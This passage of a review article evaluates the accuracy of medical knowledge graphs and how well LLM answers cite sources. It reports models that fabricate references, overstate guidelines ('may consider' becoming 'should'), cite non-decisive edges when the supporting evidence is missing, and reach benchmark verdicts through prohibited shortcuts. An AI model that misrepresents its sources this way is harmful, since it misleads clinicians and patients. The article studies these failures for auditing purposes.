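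A language model that graded the same edges reached nearly the same totals, but this doesn't show that it rejected the same edges. In one published example, it accepted drowsiness as a side effect because drowsiness is a common side effect. That is a reason to believe the edge, but it isn't evidence that the leaflet lists drowsiness.

Extracting correct facts seems to be much harder from research papers than from leaflets. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extracted graphs from papers on diabetes and scored how factual the edges were. A general language model with 32 billion parameters scored 40.2 percent, and the paper's own far smaller specialised model scored 69.8 percent. The scoring method differs from MEDAKA's, so the text alone may not explain the gap, but it is unsafe to assume that a graph mined from papers is 96.6 percent correct.

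Vittor and colleagues had a literature-search agent look for papers supporting edges already in OptimusKG. It found at least some support for 70.0 percent of 4,708 edges. The remaining 30 percent is not an error rate, since many of the unsupported edges come from genomic experiments whose findings the literature may not yet reflect. The agent also found support for about 17 percent of 1,000 pairs that the graph doesn't connect, either because it accepted inadequate evidence or because the graph lacks some true edges.

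### What ChronoMedKG's 7.3 percent measures

*ChronoMedKG* (Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues, 2026) extended the HEG-TKG approach from six diseases to 13,431. Two or three language models read each document, and the software kept an edge only if at least two of them had extracted it. This left 460,497 edges out of 13 million raw extractions. Many edges record when a symptom appears, such as heart muscle disease at ages 10 to 18 in Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

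The paper reports that 7.3 percent of the output is genuinely wrong. This is a percentage of diseases, although the paper sometimes treats it as the share of false edges. For 2,563 diseases that also appear in Orphadata, a reference database of rare diseases, the researchers compared the graph's typical age range at onset with Orphadata's.

| Graph's age range compared with Orphadata's | Share of diseases |
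|---|---|
| Inside it | 50.1% |
| One life stage away | 15.6% |
| Different level of detail | 13.8% |
| Wider, but overlapping | 6.7% |
| Distorted by a single outlying edge | 5.7% |
| No overlap, more than ten years apart | 7.3% |

Ahmed and colleagues count only the last row as an error and report an accuracy of 92.7 percent. The rows add up to 99.2 percent, a gap too large to be rounding. A stricter reader might also count the diseases whose age of onset is off by one life stage, because Ahmed and colleagues argue for the graph on the grounds that a symptom at age 3 can point to a different disease than the same symptom at 13. The comparison covers only ages of onset, so it doesn't show whether the graph's edges about drugs or genes are accurate.

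For another 6,250 diseases, none of the reference databases has an age of onset. The researchers sampled 100 of these and asked three language models whether the quotation stored with an edge supported its age range. Nine cases were unclear. In 80 of the other 91, a majority of the models found full or partial support. In all 11 failures, the extraction had kept a phrase such as "elderly onset" but left the numerical age fields empty, so a program that searches by age would miss the fact. The judge models are a weak point of this check, because in a separate test on diseases with known answers, a single judge accepted 77 percent of the correct claims and 47 percent of the wrong ones. A panel of three should do better, but the test covered only one judge.

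### Outdated edges

The ChronoMedKG paper also includes an "evidence decay" analysis, in which the median publication year of the evidence is 2015. About 27 percent of the dated edges rest on work from the past five years and 24 percent on work more than 20 years old. Despite its name, the analysis measures only the age of the evidence, not whether later work has overturned it. Old evidence is often still right, as it is for the gene behind Duchenne muscular dystrophy, whereas a metformin label from 2015 was out of date within about a year.

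MedKGent is a more direct attempt to let a graph change with the literature. Zhang and colleagues fed it abstracts in order of publication, day by day from 1975 to 2023. A language model read each abstract 50 times, and the share of runs that produced a given relation became its initial confidence. When a later abstract repeated a relation, the software combined the existing confidence *s* with the new one *s′*:

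new confidence = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *s′*)

An edge with confidence 0.7 that turns up again with confidence 0.9 rises to 0.97. The formula assumes that abstracts are independent evidence, but often they aren't. Three abstracts at the minimum confidence of 0.6 give 0.94, even if the second and third only repeat the first. Repetition never lowers the score, and it moves the edge's date forward to the latest mention, so an old belief that people keep repeating will look both certain and current.

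In MedKGent, new evidence can remove an edge only by replacing it. The graph keeps one relation per pair of entities. When a new abstract suggests a different relation, a language model uses the two relations' confidence scores and dates to choose the better one. The other is discarded, although both may be true. For example, painkillers treat headaches but can also cause them when overused.

Two experts each rated more than 86 percent of 2,767 extracted relations as correct or likely correct, and two language models gave similar figures for a larger sample. These ratings cover relations as extracted from each abstract, before the merging step, so they don't test whether the graph drops the right edges as knowledge changes. It is still unknown how many edges in a medical graph were once true and are now false.

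### Errors along a path

Many systems justify a conclusion with a path of several edges. If each edge is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a path of *n* edges is entirely correct with probability *pⁿ*. With MEDAKA's figure of 0.966, the probability for a three-edge path is 0.966³ ≈ 0.90. The other rows below do the same calculation for less accurate extractions.

| Source of the per-edge figure | One edge | Two edges | Three edges |
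|---|---|---|---|
| MEDAKA, human reviewers | 96.6% | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| MedKGent, experts (about 86%) | 86% | 74% | 64% |
| GraphMERT, specialised model | 69.8% | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| GraphMERT, general language model | 40.2% | 16.2% | 6.5% |

Errors in a real graph are rarely independent. If software merges two diseases by mistake, every edge at that node becomes suspect, and a model that misreads a stock phrase in one leaflet will probably misread it in the next. This dependence has a limited effect on the reliability of a single path. If each edge has a 96.6 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three edges in a path are right ranges from 89.8 percent (1 − 3 × 0.034), if errors never occur together, to 96.6 percent, if they always do.

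Shared errors do more damage when a system treats agreement as confirmation. If two paths to the same diagnosis run through the same faulty node, the second adds little evidence to the first. Similarly, MedKGent's confidence formula treats agreement between papers as confirmation even when they copy one another.

The way a system selects paths may make errors in the graph more harmful, because a search looks for connections and a false edge can supply one where none exists. If a system examines 20 independent candidate paths, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one contains an error is about 88 percent. The faulty path may be the one that reaches the model's initial diagnosis.

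A path can also prove very little even when every edge in it is true. One test question from Du and colleagues has a path from lutein, a plant pigment, through the gene for albumin to stomach tumours. Albumin carries many substances in the blood, so a path through it is weak evidence that the two ends are related.

### Joining patients to PrimeKG

Du and colleagues also studied how a model uses the edges it receives and what it does when some are missing. Their system, MM-KG, stores patient observations in one layer and PrimeKG in another, with explicit links between the two, so they could remove one edge or one kind of patient data and measure the effect. They used records of 51,844 patients from MIMIC-IV and 1,000 participants in ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. The main tests used fairly small open models from the Qwen3.5 family.

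The central questions require both the patient's data and the knowledge graph. One concerns an 83-year-old in intensive care who is taking the antibiotic vancomycin. Her creatinine is above 4, a sign of severe kidney impairment, but the record in the prompt includes no diagnosis of it. PrimeKG lists kidney disease as a contraindication for vancomycin. The model called vancomycin contraindicated only when it had both the laboratory values and the PrimeKG list.

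The table gives the overall results as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Information in the prompt | MIMIC-IV (3,200 questions) | ADNI (70 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic record | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| With further patient data | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| With PrimeKG edges | 0.53 | 0.55 |
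| With both | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The model evidently can connect a patient's results to the relevant edge. But in this test, an answer counts as correct if it matches PrimeKG. Doctors regularly give vancomycin to people with kidney disease, adjusting the dose and monitoring with blood tests, so the "correct" yes reflects an edge that is too broad, like the one for metformin.

In another test, the model was given five drugs a patient was receiving and had to pick the one that PrimeKG connected to the patient's condition. It chose correctly in 57.5 percent of cases. When the researchers deleted the single edge that held the answer, accuracy fell to 29.9 percent, about the same as with no graph (29.3 percent). When they shuffled the lists of edges among the five drugs, accuracy fell to 18.5 percent, slightly below chance.

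**Incomplete lists.** Du and colleagues then tested what happens when a system shortens its lists, as many do to save space in the prompt. They asked 720 yes-or-no questions about whether PrimeKG contains a given relation, such as one between a drug and a side effect.

| Edges supplied | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 | 0.483 | 0.953 |
| Complete list | 0.911 | 0.914 |

With the short lists, the model denied more than half of the true relations, probably because it took an omitted relation to be absent. Half the drugs in PrimeKG have at least 43 side effects, and the maximum is 338. The list of 12 omitted the relevant effect in 78 percent of the side-effect questions whose answer was yes. On side effects, the model scored lower with a short list (0.642) than with no list (0.725). This score is the average of sensitivity, the share of true relations the model confirmed,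 and specificity, the share of false ones it rejected. Warning the model that the list might be incomplete helped with only one type of question.

Capping the length of a list is a form of pruning that can make advice wrong even when no citation is false. If the log recorded "12 of 43 edges supplied", an auditor could at least see the risk.

A model can still make mistakes when it has a complete list of edges. For questions that required a path of two edges, one model received a prepared set of edges in its prompt that always included the right path when one existed. It answered yes 82 percent of the time and correctly rejected only 8 percent of the false paths. When the model queried the graph itself, it confirmed only 34 percent of the true two-edge paths, often because it took a failed search as evidence that no path existed.

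On 114 questions from ADNI, the model made 85 citations. All of them were to edges in its prompt, so it invented none of them. It cited the decisive edge 53 times, but the other 32 citations (38%) were to edges that didn't decide the question.

The researchers next removed the decisive edge from the 57 questions where the correct answer was yes. The model never cited the missing edge. It cited a different edge in 48 cases (84 percent) and nothing in the other 9. Du and colleagues fairly present this as evidence against fabrication, but it is less reassuring for a doctor, because the model usually still gave a citation after the edge supporting the answer had been removed.

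The final test removed the provenance labels, which showed the model where its evidence came from. Accuracy fell from 0.859 to 0.848, a difference well within chance. The labels help people trace an answer, but this test gives no evidence that they make the model more accurate.

### Edges that prescriptions contradict

Du and colleagues also compared PrimeKG with what doctors at the MIMIC-IV hospital prescribed across 183,950 admissions. Patients with a disease should receive a drug more often than other patients do if an edge records that the drug treats the disease, and less often if an edge records a contraindication. On average, patients had about three times the odds of receiving a drug recorded as a treatment for their disease, but they were no less likely than others to receive a drug recorded as contraindicated.

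To find individual edges, the researchers split the patients into two halves and looked for patterns that held in both. Prescribing supported 649 contraindications and contradicted 1,817. One contradicted edge is a plain error. PrimeKG lists the blood thinner fondaparinux as contraindicated in a dangerous reaction to heparin that doctors commonly treat with fondaparinux.

The 1,817 edges are candidates for review, not confirmed errors. Doctors may knowingly give a risky drug because the patient needs it, and people with the listed condition may be sicker and receive more drugs of every kind. Some of the edges are probably true only above a certain dose or severity. The model followed the contradicted edges about as readily as the supported ones, so a person or a separate check would have to catch any errors.

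The same caution applies to the paper's finding that in 29.9 percent of 28,582 intensive-care stays, the patient received a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for a problem visible in the laboratory results but missing from the coded diagnoses. If most of those contraindication edges are as broad as the one for vancomycin, a system that warned each time would mostly interrupt ordinary care.

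### Repairs and the evidence for them

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether ChronoMedKG, a graph whose edges include ages of onset, helps models answer 147 questions about when symptoms begin. Across three models, accuracy rose from 79.8 percent without retrieval to 82.1 percent with ChronoMedKG. The paper emphasises that, with the graph, each model correctly answered 47 to 65 percent of the questions it had got wrong. But with PrimeKG, which contains no ages, the models corrected 40 to 51 percent, so much of the improvement on these questions may come from any change to the prompt. Retrieval also made some correct answers wrong, and DeepSeek V3 gained 13 correct answers but lost 15. Because the edges record patients' ages, this work did not test whether a model gives more current advice when it can see how old the evidence is.

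Filtering seems to improve a graph. A cleaning step raised the factuality of the GraphMERT graph from 69.8 to 76.9 percent and that of the general model's graph from 40.2 to 55.6 percent. The evidence for confidence scores is weaker. ChronoMedKG has a credibility score with six components, but two, citation counts and retractions, are still empty, and the developers describe the score as uncalibrated. Only 1.6 percent of its edges have more than one supporting paper, so for nearly all edges the agreement is between models that read the same text.

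**Conflict checks.** OptimusKG also keeps one edge per pair of entities, but it stores what each source database recorded and flags combinations that may conflict. A reviewer can then see disagreements that MedKGent would have erased. This works only if the sources disagree. If they all contain the same mistake, finding it takes outside evidence such as prescribing data. The fondaparinux edge shows that such a comparison can find real errors.

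**Retraction feeds.** The clearest practical results come from Reactome, an expert-curated database of molecular processes in the human body. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong et al., 2025) describes scripts that compare Reactome's references with PubMed and with Retraction Watch, a database of retracted papers. It reports 62 retracted papers among 39,806 references. Curators then reviewed the 90 affected reactions, most of which needed correction rather than deletion. They revised 66, removed 18 and left 6 unchanged.

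Retracted articles were about eight times as common in two microRNA databases. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that they made up 116 of 8,660 sources in one and 251 of 19,281 in the other, about 1.3 percent in each, and that both databases treated them like any other evidence. Graphs mined automatically from the literature also draw on retracted articles. *Predatory Medicine* (2022) found that SemMedDB, a large collection of statements that software extracted from PubMed, contained 398 relations from records marked as retracted.

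A retraction feed misses any retraction that is absent from the lists it draws on. According to *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*, Retraction Watch listed more than 36,000 retractions when PubMed marked about 13,000, and both were probably incomplete. It is sensible to check both, as Reactome does.

No retraction feed would have flagged the old metformin label, because the FDA replaced it rather than retracting it. Detecting a replaced label requires storing the version each edge came from and comparing it with the current one. OptimusKG records the version of each source database, and its developers can rebuild the graph when new versions appear. Even after a rebuild, an edge will still be out of date if the source database's curators haven't noticed the label change.

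## Audits of citations: does the source say what the answer claims?

Even if every edge in a graph is current, the language model that writes the answer may misstate its source by adding a detail the source lacks or turning a cautious recommendation into a firm one. In a citation audit, auditors check for such mistakes by comparing each claim in an answer with its sources. Most published audits cover models that search the web, read guidelines or answer from memory, not agents that query a graph. Auditors can use the same method for these agents by treating an edge, or the document behind it, as the source.

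### How an audit works

The auditor splits the answer into separate claims. For example, "metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30, and starting it is not recommended between 30 and 45" contains two claims, and an edge might support only the first. The auditor pairs each claim with a source and decides whether the source states it. A physician can make that decision, but a language-model judge usually does because a large audit may involve tens of thousands of pairs.

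The result of a citation audit depends heavily on the auditor's choices. The auditor may accept support from any source in the answer or only from the link beside the claim. The judge may see a whole web page, an abstract or a single quoted sentence. Claims without a citation can count as failures or be excluded. How loosely the auditor defines support can make the largest difference. HEG-TKG scored 53 percent under a stricter definition and 99 percent under a looser one.

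### Checking that references exist

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check, and tools that search the literature now do well on it. OpenEvidence, a commercial service, answers doctors' questions from retrieved medical papers. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated references but found attribution errors in three abstracts. The answers averaged about 33 citations each, far more than a busy doctor would open.

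General chatbots have done worse. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, which concerns surgery for a birth defect of the urethra, reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's references but could not find 13 of DeepSeek's 39, which they classed as fabricated. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 7 percent of 2,736 references on orthopaedic questions were fabricated and only 49 percent were correct in every detail. The most common error was a wrong PubMed ID, which can lead a reader to the wrong paper even when the cited one exists.

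Lotan and colleagues did not test whether OpenEvidence's references support its claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies of the service, lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the service's limitations, but it is unclear how common these errors are. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), experts rated OpenEvidence's answers higher than those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on source quality and verifiability. These ratings are encouraging, but an expert can judge an answer easy to verify without checking each claim against the cited paper.

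### SourceCheckup

SourceCheckup is an automated audit that checks whether cited sources support an answer's claims. It tested models that are now well out of date, but later audits use much the same steps. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, which started from 1,200 web pages. A third each came from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors), and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions.

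GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five models answered it with a list of sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements. For example, a sentence giving the rate of iron-overload disease in men and women with a certain gene variant became two statements, one for each sex. GPT-4 compared every statement with every source in the same answer. A statement passed if any of the sources supported it, so the check did not detect links placed beside the wrong sentence.

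| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 without search | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Gemini Pro without search | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search nearly eliminated dead links, but 31 percent of statements were still unsupported. Over 20 percent of GPT-4's answers with search cited no sources, which accounts for some of those statements. Readers can see when a source is missing, so this failure is less deceptive than a misleading source.

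Support also varied with the source of the questions. GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80 percent of its answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30 percent of its answers to questions from Reddit. A patient-information page often contains the answer to the question drawn from it, whereas answering a forum post may require evidence from several places. Real clinical questions are probably closer to the forum posts in this respect.

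The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported. About 30 percent of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, a share similar to GPT-4's.

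To test the judge, GPT-4, three doctors assessed 284 of the pairs in the early version. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88 percent of the time, while any two doctors agreed with each other 85 percent of the time on average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority view is easier to match than one person's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about as often as they agreed with one another (81 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 88 percent).

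### From a claim to a supporting quotation

When an answer only links to a long guideline, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could save readers this work by quoting the source word for word after every claim.

The test used four US guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. In each set of three, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. A single model chose the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all fourteen models tested received the same text. They were told to answer in two or three short sentences and to follow each claim with a short quotation and the identifier of the section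 it came from.

Each answer then went through four stages:

1. **Claim.** A program split the answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. **Citation.** The claim needed a citation after it. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. **Quotation.** A program searched for the quotation in the cited section. It tolerated differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle, but not a change of wording.
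4. **Full support.** A judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received the question, the claim and the verified quotations. It decided whether they supported every point in the claim, some of them or none, or contradicted it.

The percentages below are shares of all the claims a model made. The last column shows the result after a second search of the same guideline text.

| Model | Verified quotation | Full support | Full support after second search |
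|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the fourteen models could copy a passage accurately. The weakest left out citations or changed the wording. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where a reader can't tell which claim each one supports.

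One of Claude Opus 5's answers concerned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. It advised counselling the patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk. The quotation beside it was genuine and clearly relevant, but only partly supported the advice.

| Part of the claim | In the quotation? |
|---|---|
| Counsel the patient about low-dose aspirin | Yes |
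| 81 mg a day | Yes |
| To reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia | Yes |
| Start from 12 weeks | No |

The judge marked this claim as partly supported. A reader who skims the quotation will see the same drug, dose and purpose, and may assume that it also covers the starting date. But whether a patient who is eight weeks pregnant should take aspirin yet depends on that date.

### Why Claude Opus 5 scored half as high as GPT-5.4

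Claude Opus 5 scored low almost entirely because its quotations supported only part of the claim. The judge found only two cases in which the quotations supported no part of the claim, and none in which they contradicted it.

Sentence length explains only about a sixth of the gap between GPT-5.4, which fully supported 77 percent of its quoted claims, and Opus 5, which fully supported 38 percent. Longer sentences contain more details to support, and more than half of Opus 5's quoted claims were at least 35 words long, compared with 29 percent of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4, with its own success rate at each length, its score would have risen to about 45 percent. GPT-5.4 also did better on sentences of similar length. Among quoted claims under 25 words, it fully supported 81 percent and Opus 5 fully supported 59 percent.

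The instructions also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a "short" passage. When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, the share of claims fully supported rose from 37.1 to 54.0 percent for Opus 5 and from 75.6 to 88.2 percent for GPT-5.4, but most of the gap between the two models remained. Gemini 3.8 Flash quoted about as much text as Opus 5 relative to the length of its claims and fully supported about twice as many, so the amount of quoted text doesn't explain the gap either. Most likely, Opus 5 often combined details from several places in the guideline and quoted only some of them.

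The second search fits this explanation. For each claim with an unsupported detail, DeepSeek V4 Flash looked for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that the answering model had received. A program then checked that the passage it returned was really there. For Opus 5, the search succeeded in 316 of 345 cases. The published counts account for all 658 of its claims:

| Result for Claude Opus 5 | Claims |
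|---|---|
| Quotations fully support the claim | 244 |
| Missing detail found in the second search | 316 |
| Missing detail not found | 29 |
| Claim overstates what the quotation says | 54 |
| Quotations support no part of the claim | 2 |
| No verified quotation | 13 |

The first two rows add up to 85.1 percent, so most of the unsupported details were evidently in the text Opus 5 had received and were not invented. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the program confirmed only that each recovered passage exists, and nobody reports having checked by hand that it supplies the missing detail. Finding support afterwards also doesn't prove the model relied on that passage when it wrote the answer.

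The 54 overstatements would worry a doctor more than the missing quotations. In 40 of them, the claim was firmer than the guideline, as when "may consider" becomes "should". In nine, the claim extended a recommendation to more people than the guideline did, and in five it presented an association as a cause. Calling metformin contraindicated at an eGFR of 38 would also be an overstatement. Searching again cannot fix such claims, because the error is in their wording.

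These results come from a single run. In two repeat runs, Opus 5 reached about 43 percent and GPT-5.4 reached 81 and 79 percent, so the large gap between the models persisted even though the exact figures varied. The test was also fairly easy, since each question came from a guideline subsection that contained the answer. Support would probably be lower on questions the guidelines don't cover.

### Citation formats

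Models that cite from memory have a harder task, and the citation format affects how they fail. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) developed two small language models that judge whether a PubMed abstract supports a claim. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 each to answer 40 medical questions using seven citation formats, then audited the answers with one of the small models.

When the models had to cite PMIDs, every number matched a real PubMed record, but 96 percent of GPT-4o's matched citations and 86 percent of GPT-5's did not support the claims they were cited for. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so a wrong guess usually matches another paper's record. Ahmed and colleagues found this pattern when they asked for PMIDs from models without search.

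Fewer citations matched a PubMed record when they were written as ordinary references, such as in the Vancouver style common in medical journals, but the matches were better. Of the matched citations in the five ordinary formats, 43 to 56 percent failed to support their claims, with little difference between the two models. A format in which a bad citation visibly fails to match any record is safer than one in which it leads to a random paper.

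Jin and colleagues treat any reference that their software can't match to PubMed as fabricated, even if it is a real book or government web page. Only about half of the references in the APA and MLA styles matched, and the matching software may have caused some of the failures.

### Guidelines with faulty citations

The guidelines that these systems cite sometimes have faulty citations of their own. Jin and colleagues collected 6,152 guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025 and extracted about 57,000 statements that each cited a single source. Med-V1 flagged about 5 percent as partly or strongly contradicting that source. Two people reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32 as misattributions. If that rate held for all the flagged statements, roughly 1.5 percent of the 57,000 would contradict their sources. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the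 statements that Med-V1 did not flag.

Of the 32 confirmed cases, 17 were about whether a treatment works. One guideline states that patients who exercised their legs before a knee replacement had better physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cites found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

Suppose a system extracts the edge *preoperative exercise, improves, physical function* from this guideline and links to the right paragraph. An audit that compares the answer with the guideline will find full support. Someone will find the mistake only by also checking the trial that the guideline cites. This is a good reason to record both the guideline and the study behind its statement for important recommendations.

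### How reliable are automated judges?

A model that judges citations needs the text of the source. In the first HEG-TKG comparison, models that lacked it gave high marks for verifiability to answers that cited nothing. Models that have the text agree with people fairly well. *MedCite* (2025), which describes a method for generating medical citations, reports that its automatic scores correlate well with experts' scores. But a judge can rank systems correctly and still give percentages that are too low or too high.

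Recent judges seem to err on the strict side. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two authors independently labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 64 and the other on 62, and the judge was stricter in every disagreement. Of the 30 claims that the judge called partly supported, one author considered four fully supported and the other five. If the same proportion applied to Claude Opus 5, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37 percent to roughly 45 to 47 percent, still far below GPT-5.4's.

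The figures also depend on which model is the judge. The share of Opus 5's quoted claims rated fully supported was 38 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge, 39 percent with GPT-5 mini and 30 percent with Grok 4.3. GPT-5.4's share was much higher with all three judges, at between 64 and 77 percent.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found a similar bias in an audit of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. They used an open model called HallOumi to judge support. Its labels differed from those of human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and the coders had marked 16 of those 19 as supported when HallOumi had not. The researchers used this sample to correct their main result, which raised the share of cited statements with support from 47 to 57 percent, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 45 to 69 percent.

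Some of this strictness may come from rejecting small medical inferences. For example, a guideline might say that patients should not take ACE inhibitors during pregnancy, and an answer might cite it to say that a pregnant patient should not take lisinopril. A doctor knows that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor and would accept the citation. A judge whose instructions forbid outside knowledge may reject it, because the quotation never mentions lisinopril. In the quotation test, DeepSeek V4 Flash was told not to use outside knowledge and to choose the harsher verdict when in doubt. It is unclear how many of the disputed verdicts involved such inferences.

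A more lenient judge could also accept the step from "this patient has chronic kidney disease" to "metformin is contraindicated", which looks like a small medical inference but is wrong for many patients. One solution is to have the judge report each missing step separately, so that a pharmacist can accept the one about lisinopril and reject the one about metformin.

People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In a check of Med-V1's training data, three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 claims as supported, contradicted or neither. Each annotator's ratings matched their later consensus on only 73 to 78 claims. Reviewers examined 200 of Med-V1's apparent errors on standard tests and concluded that about 64 percent of its answers were also acceptable. A judge's score of 73 percent on such a test, about what Med-V1 and much larger models achieve, therefore understates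 how often it is right.

**False alarms.** When unsupported claims are rare, many of the claims that even a good judge flags will be false alarms. Consider a judge that catches 90 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If 300 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, it would flag 340, and 270 of those flags (79 percent) would be correct. If only 20 were unsupported, it would flag 116, and 18 of those flags (16 percent) would be correct.

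This may partly explain why doctors confirmed 105 of 110 statements that SourceCheckup marked as unsupported, while reviewers confirmed only 32 of Med-V1's 100 alerts about guidelines. Med-V1 also had to detect contradictions, which is harder, using only titles and abstracts. As citations improve, reviewers at a hospital that audits its system will spend more of their time on false alarms.

### Supported answers and correct answers

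Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether better-supported answers were more accurate. They put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. GPT-4.1 then graded the AI Overviews against physician-written lists of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain.

The share of supported statements was almost unrelated to the grade for accuracy and completeness, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without citations scored 40.4 percent on average and those with citations scored 39.2 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. On short questions, the correlation was 0.06.

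Both measurements contain errors, and the typical overview with citations had only about four statements that HallOumi could check. Such noise hides weak relationships, so the true correlation is probably somewhat above 0.01, but a strong one would still have been visible. AI Overviews draw on the open web, so the result might differ for a system limited to good guidelines. Still, this is among the most direct evidence available on whether claim support predicts correctness, and it gives little reason to treat an answer as safer because its citations support its claims.

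Omissions are one likely reason. Of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, about 89 percent were for missing content and 11 percent were for incorrect statements. A citation audit starts from the sentences in the answer, so it can't detect a missing warning. The label could support every sentence of an answer that advises starting metformin, even if the answer leaves out that the patient is about to have a scan with contrast dye. To find omissions, an auditor needs a separate list of what the answer should contain.

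Citations to a patient's own record can mislead in the same way. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems with questions about 750 cases drawn from real hospital records. The systems gave the correct verdict in 65 to 76 percent of cases. Scores fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the researchers counted only correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut.

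One of the questions is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Under the benchmark's rules, a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's usual level is enough for a yes, and the agent must look at every result in that period. Suppose a patient's usual level is 1.0 mg/dL, and the results are 1.1 on the first day after the scan and 1.4 on the second. An agent that cites only the first result and reports no kidney injury has cited a real result accurately but reached the wrong conclusion.

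## Expert review: are the references sound, and why do diagnoses still fail?

Developers can ask medical specialists to rate the references in whole answers, instead of having a language model judge single claims. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026) reports such a review for DeepRare, a multi-agent system for diagnosing rare diseases. The specialists rated 95.4 percent of the references as accurate, yet on average DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57 percent of cases. Specialists also classified 200 of its failures, so we can ask how many could have been prevented by better references.

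### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

DeepRare has three layers. The central layer is a host, a language model (DeepSeek-V3 by default) that directs the work, makes the diagnoses and keeps the results of every search in a memory bank. The second layer is six "agent servers", each with its own tools for a task such as searching the literature or analysing genes. The outer layer is the sources: PubMed, Wikipedia, the open web, the rare-disease databases Orphanet and OMIM, and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases. Another source, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), is structured much like a medical knowledge graph, although DeepRare has no single graph at its core. The HPO contains more than 18,000 terms for abnormal findings and over 156,000 annotations that link them to hereditary diseases.

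A case goes through six steps:

1. A language model extracts the patient's findings from the notes, and software matches each one to an HPO term. It drops any finding without a close match.
2. Search agents retrieve articles, web pages and similar past cases. A smaller model summarises the documents and discards those that aren't about medicine.
3. Two existing diagnostic programs and a language model working from memory each suggest diseases.
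4. The host drafts a list of five diagnoses. If the patient's genes have been sequenced, a program called Exomiser ranks the variants and the host revises the list.
5. In a "self-reflection" step, DeepRare looks up each proposed disease by name, and the host judges whether the diagnosis is correct. If it rejects all of them, DeepRare starts again with a wider search.
6. The host writes up the final five diagnoses, each with a few sentences of reasoning and numbered citations, and adds a reference list.

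The first step, extracting terms from the patient record, can lose information. Physicians who checked the extracted terms for 366 patient records judged 13.1 percent of the results incorrect. In one record, the software reduced recurrent low blood sugar after birth with convulsions to "hypoglycemia; seizures", losing the word "recurrent". The host also receives the original notes when it makes its diagnosis, so it may recover such details.

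The host writes the citations itself. It is instructed not to invent references, but also to cite as many as it can. A program then removes any link that is malformed or returns an error, which tests only whether a web page responds. The host may also cite the suggestions from step 3. In one published example, several references are labelled "LLM-generated diagnoses", so they point to another model's output instead of a document.

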